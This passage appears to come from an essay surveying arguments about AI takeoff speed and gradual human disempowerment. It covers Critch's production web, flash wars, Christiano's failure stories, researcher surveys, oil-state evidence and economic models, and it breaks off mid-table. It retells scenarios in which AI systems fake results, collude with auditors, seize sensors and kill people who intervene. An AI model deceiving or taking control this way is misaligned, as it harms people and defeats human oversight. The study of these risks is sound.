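Critch then changes the details, but every variant ends the same way. In one variant, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Governments find they could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

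Critch calls this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A company that refuses to automate loses business to companies that automate, so realigning or shutting down a single company changes little.

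Critch accepted that one could also explain the disaster by listing what each company did, and that giving every AI a strong preference against pushing people aside would help. Explaining it by the overall process suggests different remedies, such as weaker competitive pressure and better ways for companies to cooperate. Some processes of this kind are useful. Critch endorsed a proposal for markets in which regulators compete to control AI risks, because such markets might keep up with technology that nobody directs centrally.

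The variants show that the outcome needn't depend on which job is automated first. They are much weaker evidence that the outcome would be hard to avoid, because they all rest on assumptions that critics dispute, namely that competition rewards full automation and that no group of governments manages to limit it.

### Flash wars and flash economies

Critch's essay treats the speed of takeoff and the number of powers as separate matters. It covers only cases with several powers, and in some of these the takeoff is fast.

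In the *flash war*, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and, as a deterrent, set them to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, Critch has people make the final decision, but they are under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so a false report leads to the same war. Better detectors would reduce the danger, but the policy of answering a threat with total destruction also contributes to it. A slower war would leave more time for someone to make peace, though Critch thought even a slow one could destroy humanity if both sides kept building more lethal robots.

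The *flash economy* is a production web that forms within about a year. A fictional company invents a digital currency and releases free software that can negotiate in ordinary language. Developers use it to build automated organisations that arrange deals between companies and take a cut. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict how human institutions will behave, and some start their own AI research. Several run anonymous news sites that publish true information to make companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150, the automated organisations work with almost every major company.

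Few people object, because the organisations give away houses and food, and governments have trouble opposing something that looks so beneficial. In the second year the organisations begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and leads to five more every day until it runs out of materials. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. As in the slow versions, people then discover that they depend on an economy they can't stop.

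The flash economy scenario assumes a lot, since extraordinarily capable AI must spread through free software within weeks. Still, it describes a fast takeoff in which people lose influence through dependence and trade, without a single AI defeating everyone else. If this is possible, wide distribution of AI contributes more to this kind of failure than slowness does. Slowness matters mainly because it makes wide distribution more likely.

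### Christiano's challenge to Critch

Christiano, commenting on Critch's post, asked where the production web goes wrong, and at what point a firm in it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that a firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as possible. If oxygen were running out, a loyal AI would probably work as hard at securing it as at building factories. A loyal AI executive should also be willing to explain to a worried board what was happening.

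One possible answer is that firms which spend anything on people lose ground to firms which reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect much too weak. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, an owner saves a fraction s, the average owner saves S, and the economy grows by a factor G, then the owner keeps the following fraction of their original share:

fraction kept = G^(s/S − 1)

In Christiano's example, the average owner saves 99 percent, one owner saves 95 percent, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. Under the formula, that one owner's share falls by about 31 percent (Christiano's rough figure was half). An owner who saves only 50 percent keeps about 1 percent of the original share but is about 100 times richer than at the start. People who consume a lot could thus lose most of their share of the economy to those who save more, but this doesn't explain why they would run out of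 food.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that something very close to perfect may still not be good enough. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The AI executive might begin by checking its decisions with the board. The board would then notice that these meetings slowed the company down and ask for fewer of them. The executive might warn that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted, but the board would tell it to go ahead, and it would follow that instruction as it had all the others. Every board would prefer that all boards stopped doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law might get in the way.

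Christiano was unpersuaded, and considered an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want a central example of misalignment. Shulman added that governments would have AI advisers too, which, if honest, would tell leaders that the race was going to kill them. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China had a GDP of more than $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else. Critch thought these governments might fail to agree, and gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by one power.

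Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction, since Critch never fully explains why loyal systems would let their owners starve. Critch's board example is more convincing as an account of how people could lose influence. A board could give up its meetings for good business reasons and later find that it no longer understood the company well enough to resume them. Whether this could happen to everyone while each AI remained loyal was still disputed in 2025 and 2026.

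### A diffuse failure in a more careful world

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a similar story he had already written, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which misaligned AI clearly causes the disaster. In the story, AI systems design and run factories, choose investments and plan for wars that would be too fast for people to follow. People can no longer judge the plans, so they judge the results. Some early results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure that messages from the city say everything is fine.

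Society handles this rather well. It penalises systems when a fraud comes to light, audits the auditors and installs so many cameras that corrupting one achieves little. Each repair works, but together the protections become too complicated for people to understand. People could still shut everything down, though no country could do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. They also train AI systems to warn them of danger, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, and after a while nobody can tell which ones are true.

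In the end the systems take control of the sensors, replace the data with images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The experts aren't very surprised. They can't point to one event they should have prevented, because by then they had no way to build sensors they could trust. As in the 2019 account, a slow loss of understanding ends in a violent takeover, but here it happens to people who took the problem seriously. Christiano thought the details were fairly unlikely, because alignment is harder and society more competent in the story than Christiano expected.

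The story assumes about three years between the world becoming rather strange and progress becoming explosive. Christiano's own guess was 3 to 30 years. He thought a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems. He therefore expected extra time to reduce the risk of diffuse failure as well.

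### Two risks that fall at different rates

Sammy Martin, a researcher who compared these scenarios in 2021, accepted that a slower takeoff reduces both kinds of risk, but argued in a comment on Critch's post that it reduces the danger from a single AI much more than the danger from many interacting systems. If takeoff is slow enough, Martin argued, the danger from a single AI would become minimal and diffuse failure would be the main danger left.

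The table uses invented numbers to make the argument easier to follow. Its last column changes one of them to illustrate a stronger claim, which Martin does not make. For simplicity, the two failures never happen together in this example.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff, as Martin argues | Slow takeoff, stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from a single system | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Risk of diffuse failure | 10% | 6% | 15% |
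| Total risk | 40% | 9% | 18% |
| Diffuse share of total | 25% | 67% | 83% |

In Martin's version, diffuse failure grows from a quarter of the total risk to two thirds because the single-system risk falls tenfold while the diffuse risk falls by less than half. The diffuse risk would rise, as in the last column, only if growing dependence over the extra years did more harm than the added time to respond did good. Martin supports only the weak version of the case for gradual disempowerment.

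Diffuse failure is also a broader category than gradual disempowerment, because it includes flash wars and endings like that of Part II. If half of the 6 percent in Martin's column were sudden takeovers by groups of AI systems, the risk of sudden takeover would be 6 percent (3 from single systems and 3 from groups) and the risk of gradual disempowerment 3 percent. Using Martin's comparison to argue that gradual disempowerment is likelier therefore also requires showing that most diffuse failures stay gradual, and the stories from this period give little reason to think they do.

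Martin gave a reason to expect the diffuse risk to fall. For a slow takeoff to go wrong, people have to keep deploying the systems for years despite good reasons and opportunities to stop, whereas in a fast takeoff the systems become dangerous before anyone can respond. Martin couldn't find an exact historical precedent for such a long failure to coordinate, though the response to COVID-19 and the approach to the Second World War came fairly close.

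In a longer analysis later that year, Martin contrasted two precedents for AI, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. Governments did not treat nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons to be used in every war of the 1950s, which suggests that they can leave a dangerous technology alone even when it offers an advantage. But countries kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared. AI would be more like fossil fuels if its profits came long before its harms and the harms fell mostly on people outside the company responsible. Part I has both features, while the flash war looks more like the nuclear case because its destruction is immediate and shared.

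Martin also noticed that slow failure depends on how well repairs work. If people can fix misbehaving systems indefinitely, there is no disaster, and if repairs never work, early accidents may frighten governments into stopping. The dangerous case is in between, as in Christiano's careful society, where repairs work for years, people hand over more decisions as a result, and the repairs then fail on more capable systems.

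### What researchers thought likely

By August 2020, *What failure looks like* had changed the discussion enough that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett included both of its parts in a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They sent the survey to 135 people, received 75 responses, and published a short account as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Respondents imagined that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

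One of the survey's scenarios, "Superintelligence", was a rapid takeover by a single hostile system. Two others corresponded to Christiano's Part I and Part II, and the remaining two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20 percent.

Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. For rapid takeover by a single system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice).

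The results only modestly support the claim about slow takeoff. Researchers took gradual failure about as seriously as the better-known single takeover, but they were not asked to assume a slow takeoff, so their answers mix beliefs about how fast takeoff will be with beliefs about what would happen at each speed. The definitions also count against gradual failure, because Part I covered only cases in which neither Part II nor the single takeover also occurred. A respondent who shared Christiano's view that a takeover would follow within about a year therefore had to put most futures that began with gradual failure in another category.

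Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single takeover since they began working in the field, which is the clearest sign of a shift. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that these researchers might simply have learned of other scenarios that could happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

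## Why economies and states serve people, and how AI could end that (2025)

Christiano and Critch described people losing control of firms and governments, but neither explained in much detail why people have any control now. Kulveit and colleagues began with that question in January 2025. Firms and governments serve people partly because people can direct them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Better AI could end that dependence, and votes and purchases might then count for less.

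Kulveit and colleagues call the first kind of influence explicit and the second implicit. They use *alignment* for how far any system, from a piece of software to a national economy, gives people what they want. A hospital's need for nurses is a source of *implicit alignment*. The hospital has to pay its nurses and treat them tolerably, even if its managers dislike them and nobody has voted to make it do so. The nurses can then spend their pay on things they want.

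The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
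4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even lose the means to survive.

Most of the argument depends on the third claim, which is also the hardest to test, because no economy or state has ever run without people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend isn't enough, but later critics dispute this. A version for a 2025 machine-learning conference has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

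The loss of influence can stop at *relative disempowerment*, where people stay well off, or continue to *absolute disempowerment*, where they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

### The economy

American workers receive about 60 percent of GDP as pay, a share that has barely moved in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. (The figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending.) Most people can buy coffee because they earned money by working, and the coffee reaches them because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted to earn money too. People's spending now decides what the economy produces, but if AI did the work, they would no longer earn wages to spend.

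Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may do both, which would leave displaced workers without harder jobs to move into.

Like Critch, they expect competition to push firms in this direction. AI is also easier to scale, because training an expert takes years, whereas a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it can afford. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for human workers, while few equivalent rules apply to AI.

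Human skills can decline before AI is good enough to replace them. If students and hospitals expect AI to read X-rays in ten years, students have less reason to spend those years learning to do it, and hospitals have less reason to train anyone. If the AI turns out worse than expected, hospitals may still have to use it because too few radiologists are left. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which expectations of AI reduce investment in human skills and the shortage of skills makes AI more necessary. This is their best support for the premise that dependence makes decisions hard to reverse.

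Explicit influence also weakens. Strikes achieve little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and boycotts achieve little if households buy only a small part of what firms sell.

In the relative version, output grows quickly and people live comfortably on dividends or state payments. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, and most economic activity may eventually serve no human purpose, as in Alexander's ascended economy. In the absolute version, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some of the things people need. People might be unable to afford housing even if entertainment is almost free.

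People whose share of the economy shrinks do not necessarily become poorer. In Christiano's reply to Critch, a person who saved too little loses about 99 percent of their share but still ends up about 100 times richer. But if the supply of land stays fixed and its price rises in line with total output, that person can buy only about a hundredth as much land as before. How badly people fare would then depend on how much of what they need is in limited supply despite growth, and on whether the law reserves some of it for them.

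### Wages that rise before they collapse

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the loss of wages with a graph adapted from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks. People can still do any task, but firms need them only for the ones machines can't yet do.

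Automation has two opposite effects on pay. It makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, and it crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. Investment in machines also helps workers, because each additional machine makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. People remain scarce, and well paid, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. If automation gets ahead of investment, this condition fails. Some people then do jobs that a machine could do, and their wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

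For Korinek and Suh's choice of parameters, with L set to 1, the wage while labour is still scarce is

w = 0.5 × (1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]².

Their starting values are Φ = 0.608 and K = 4.6. The table uses the formula to compare wages at that level of capital and at double it. The units are arbitrary, and the lowest value wages reach is 0.50.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, K = 4.6 | Wage, K = 9.2 |
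|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If capital doubles while automation advances from 61 to 70 percent of tasks, the wage rises from 1.40 to 2.19, and workers might reasonably conclude that AI is good for them. If automation then reaches 90 percent with no further investment, the wage falls to 0.52, even though only people do the remaining 10 percent of tasks.

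Korinek and Suh simulated the full race, letting households choose how much to invest. When machines take 20 years to learn every task, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years are up. When machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. Output eventually grows 18 percent a year, close to the 19 percent implied by Christiano's four-year doubling. In a third simulation, AI quickly learns a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover from about year nine, once investment has caught up.

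Wages can also keep rising forever if some tasks always remain beyond machines and automation is slow enough. With the same parameters, wages collapse for good only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, compared with 1 percent in the "business as usual" simulation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a summary of these scenarios, warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it never reaches every task. Korinek and Suh add that a society could keep some jobs for people on principle, such as judge and priest, and that enough of these jobs could hold wages up.

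So labour can lose its value without a slow takeoff, and faster automation makes the loss more likely. But the simulations are only about pay. They take the speed of automation as given and assume that a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even when wages collapse. They don't show who would own the capital in reality, or whether owners would keep any control over it.

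### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, enforce their rule and run the administration, and even a dictator needs them to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence on people helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

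Taxes are the simplest case. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. If AI firms produce most of the output and pay most of the tax, the government gains more from building power stations for them than from building schools.

A government that relies on human security forces can't mistreat them, or the communities they come from, so badly that they overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd that might include a cousin, and using drones instead would remove that reason for refusal. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it begins, which would weaken the threat of revolt even if some soldiers remained human.

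People write laws and use judgement in applying them. AI could draft laws so long and complex that citizens need AI to find out what they are allowed to do. Like Christiano's inspectors, an official reviewing an AI's ruling might need help from another AI.

Governments have strong reasons to make these changes anyway. Rival states may gain an advantage by making them first. AI administrators may be cheaper and more consistent than human ones, and if they work as intended, they don't take bribes or build a following of their own.

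Relative disempowerment could look like good government. Crime falls, services improve and elections take place on schedule, while ministers ask AI systems what to legislate and what existing law means. Under absolute disempowerment, the state puts its own survival first and treats human judgement as a source of error or a security risk. People lose basic freedoms and can no longer understand the rules that govern them.

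This part of the argument may underrate votes. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that a group can keep political power after its labour stops mattering. The counterexample is imperfect, because humans still count the votes, serve as the soldiers who obey the winner, and do the work that funds the pensions. The main uncertainty is whether votes would be enough to keep that power if humans did none of those jobs.

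### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to invent them, pass them on and choose among them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with biological evolution. A useful recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it, and a belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. This dependence on people limits how harmful ideas can be, but only loosely, since many harmful ideologies have lasted for generations.

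AI can write songs and arguments, recommend them to others and learn from the results. Ideas could spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not those ideas help anyone. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, later models trained on them, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because AI systems could copy it easily.

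Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce more persuasive forms of manipulation faster than people can learn to recognise them. Societies took decades to learn to resist spam and online radicalisation.

In the relative version, human art may flourish while its wider influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and audiences but remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute version, people can no longer understand the culture, or AI systems use it to manipulate people for the systems' own purposes. The cultural case is the least developed of the three. It has no counterpart to the wage model and no measure of how much influence people would have to lose before they could no longer resist.

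### The evidence from oil states

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a partial precedent for a government funded by AI profits. If the comparison is sound, oil income should make governments less answerable to their citizens. Political scientists disagree about whether this effect, known as the political resource curse, exists.

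Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for an effect of oil. For example, Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to see whether individual countries became less democratic as their resource income rose.

Haber and Menaldo began with graphs of 53 countries that relied on oil or other resources. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in eight countries and in the same direction in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. One of their main regressions covered 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and controlled for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes in each year. More oil income was associated with slightly more democracy in that regression. They concluded that there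 was no resource curse.

The political scientist Michael Ross, whose earlier work had found that oil hinders democracy, replied with a colleague in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014). They used the same data and criticised the graphs for having no comparison group. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states did so faster, as one would expect if oil held democracy back.

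The long time span also hid a change in how much oil money governments received. No country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the state's share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. If oil money strengthens rulers only when they receive it, most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about the effect.

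Andersen and Ross compared how often countries became democratic before and after this change. Here an oil producer is a country with at least 100 dollars of oil income per person a year.

| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, other countries | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil has about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, and an oil producer about 29 percent. For producers with more than 500 dollars of oil income per person, the chance of becoming democratic in a given year is only 0.74 percent. Andersen and Ross then let the effect of oil change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's regression. When they placed the change anywhere from 1982 to 1990, the combined effect of oil afterwards became clearly negative.

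Their reply is convincing for the period since about 1980, but the effect is modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, and they concede that they can't prove that the transfer of profits to governments caused the change.

The timing suggests that it matters who collects the money from AI. As long as AI companies keep most of their profits and taxes on wages still fund the state, a government resembles that of an oil-producing country in the 1950s, when foreign firms took the profit. The danger would grow once most of the government's budget came from taxing or owning AI.

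Andersen and Ross also cite other studies which found that oil income helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. On this evidence, AI revenue would be more likely to keep a dictator in power than to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. This seriously limits the analogy, because Kulveit and colleagues expect democracies to lose their responsiveness too.

Yet oil states have always needed engineers, clerks and soldiers, and a ruler who loses the army can still fall. AI might replace those people too, which could make its effect much stronger than that of oil. We can't test this with the oil data, so the fear that democracies would also fail rests on theory.

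### The intelligence curse and a tax on AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a parallel argument based almost entirely on a comparison with oil. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten those organisations' hold on power. The *intelligence curse* is the loss of this incentive once AI brings in the money instead. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise closer to the roughly 75 percent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

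They expect companies to replace workers from the bottom up. A firm first hires fewer junior staff and gives the work to AI instead, which is easier than dismissing anyone. As the AI improves, the firm stops hiring at the next level, and a recession or a bad quarter gives it a reason for layoffs. Eventually only the top executives remain, and some boards may replace them too. If many firms did this, few people would gain the experience to run a company without AI.

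Some jobs might survive because people prefer humans to do them, much as Cowen expected of personal services. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has little reason to pay for schools.

Oil states show how differently rulers can treat people they don't need. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly over $8,000 per person in natural resource income between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. Oman resembles relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment.

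Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push some autocrats to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect people from a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They draw a historical parallel from a study of technology and competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm large numbers of ordinary men, and inequality fell. Drones could shift power back to a small elite.

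Norway is Drago and Laine's main hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. A reader commenting on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from Congo, another of its examples, in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. This is a fair objection to the two-country comparison, though not to the wider study.

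Drago and Laine assume that powerful people will stay in charge of AI, at least for a while, and take most of the gains, so their argument is partly about power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues think those people may lose control too.

One response is to replace the lost tax revenue while governments still want to help their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. They use a formula from Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most revenue that a labour tax can raise, as a share of GDP:

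maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60 percent of income, the maximum is 37.5 percent of GDP. If workers receive 10 percent, it falls to about 9 percent.

Under the proposal, a 10 percent tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would send 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them, so countries without AI companies would also gain revenue. Data-centre operators would count the tokens, charge a standard rate when they couldn't verify the count, and inspect the model as a last resort. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so.

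The proposal addresses the loss of revenue better than the loss of influence. A government funded by token taxes still doesn't need its citizens' work. If it redistributes the money, people gain income but become more dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn about redistribution in general. Because the tax exempts business use, a firm that replaces its accountants with AI would apparently pay no extra tax. The tax could fund a state like Norway, but only where voters can still make the government spend the money on them.

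### Which steps need a slow takeoff

Labour can lose its value quickly, but schools, armies and political habits take longer to change.

| Step | Does it need a slow takeoff? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wages collapse | No | Faster automation makes this more likely. |
| People stop learning skills before AI can replace them | Yes | Students and employers need years to act on their expectations. |
| Firms hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals | Partly | Rivals need comparable AI and some time to copy one another. |
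| Governments stop relying on taxes from work | No | This follows from the fall in wages, if governments can tax AI profits. |
| Governments replace soldiers and officials | Partly | Software spreads quickly, but governments must build drones and robots. |
| Governments neglect people they no longer need | No, but it needs time | Institutions can change during the takeoff or after it. |
| AI changes which ideas spread | No, but it needs time | New habits and beliefs can also spread after the takeoff. |

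The oil data suggest that politics responds slowly to money. Andersen and Ross found that the effect of oil income was almost five times as large when measured over five years instead of one. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would end before a government had completed one annual budget under the new conditions. People could still lose influence in the years afterwards, unless the strongest AI had already taken control or given it to someone.

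The forum reader who objected to the comparison of Norway and Congo also thought that Drago and Laine's scenario requires AI progress to stop just when AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous. The scenario only requires progress to be slow enough that institutions adapt to people's lost economic value before AI becomes dangerous. Drago and Laine expect a fairly slow takeoff with several competing powers, because robots take time to build and AI can't learn everything from digital data. If they are wrong, and AI becomes able to seize power a year after it can do most office work, governments will still depend on human soldiers and many human taxpayers when the takeover comes.

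## Why there may be no single moment to step in (2024–2026)

People who lose influence step by step might notice and take it back. Arguments for gradual disempowerment include three reasons why they wouldn't, which are easy to confuse. People may not see when the loss becomes permanent. They may see it coming but find no single company or government they could stop to prevent it. Or they may know exactly what to switch off but depend on it too much to do so. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a country that heats its homes with one neighbour's gas can see the danger and name the supplier, and its only obstacle to giving up the gas is how hard it would be to live without it.

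### No visible threshold

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into people's homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. None of these problems threatens humanity's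 survival by itself. Kasirzadeh calls what follows a "perfect storm". An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, unstable markets crash, and people riot. Distrust and crises at home keep governments from organising a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The blackout is a visible turning point in this story, but people couldn't see the earlier date after which a blackout would be fatal. Kasirzadeh draws the build-up as a zigzag with partial recoveries, and each recovery would presumably persuade some people that society was coping. The paper doesn't locate the critical thresholds, and it treats early warning signs as an open question.

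One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness explains how trouble could spread but not why it would last, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

Gradual disempowerment does not require a collapse. Power grids and markets might work better than ever, so no blackout would reveal the damage. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Gradual disempowerment would not fit that definition. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that philosophical models of AI risk need to allow for more kinds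 of causes.

Kokotajlo has argued that economic statistics could move too late to show governments the threshold. As Davidson also warned, growth speeds up only some time after the AI that causes it exists. The point of no return may depend on different abilities from those that speed up growth, and follow them after a different delay. An AI that is very good at persuasion, for example, could change who holds power long before anyone has built enough robots to raise output. The point of no return and the rise in growth could therefore be years apart. Kokotajlo thought that the point of no return would probably come first, though it could also come later.

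Kokotajlo's main precedent is the European conquests. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up only around 1850, so anyone who waited for faster growth before resisting would have been about 150 years late. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on such comparisons. Christiano was unconvinced and still expected growth to speed up first, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and could deploy them before much better versions appeared.

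Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for a takeover than for gradual disempowerment. An AI that seizes power only has to defeat its opponents. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because firms and ministries give people's work to AI, and a change that large should appear somewhere in the statistics. The statistics might still be hard to interpret, because growth can slow at first while firms pay to reorganise around a new technology, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise shortly before they collapse.

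Steady progress in AI can also change employment abruptly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which people and copies of an AI sort themselves into competing firms. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguish *competence*, how well a firm's members do their tasks, from *coordination*, how well they work together as the firm grows. In their worked example, a firm with m members produces

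output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1),

where L is the firm's competence and c its average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, and the last is the cost of keeping everyone in step. Output per member is highest when m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. Human coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six people. A balanced team has a competence of 5 and produces 13.8 per person.

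Now suppose the AI's competence stays at 4 while its coordination improves. A copy costs 1 to run, and each person could earn 1 elsewhere, so the kind of firm that produces more per member can charge less. The table applies the formula to firms of the best size.

| AI coordination | Output per AI copy | Output per person in a human team | Human specialists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 |
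| 0.82 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |

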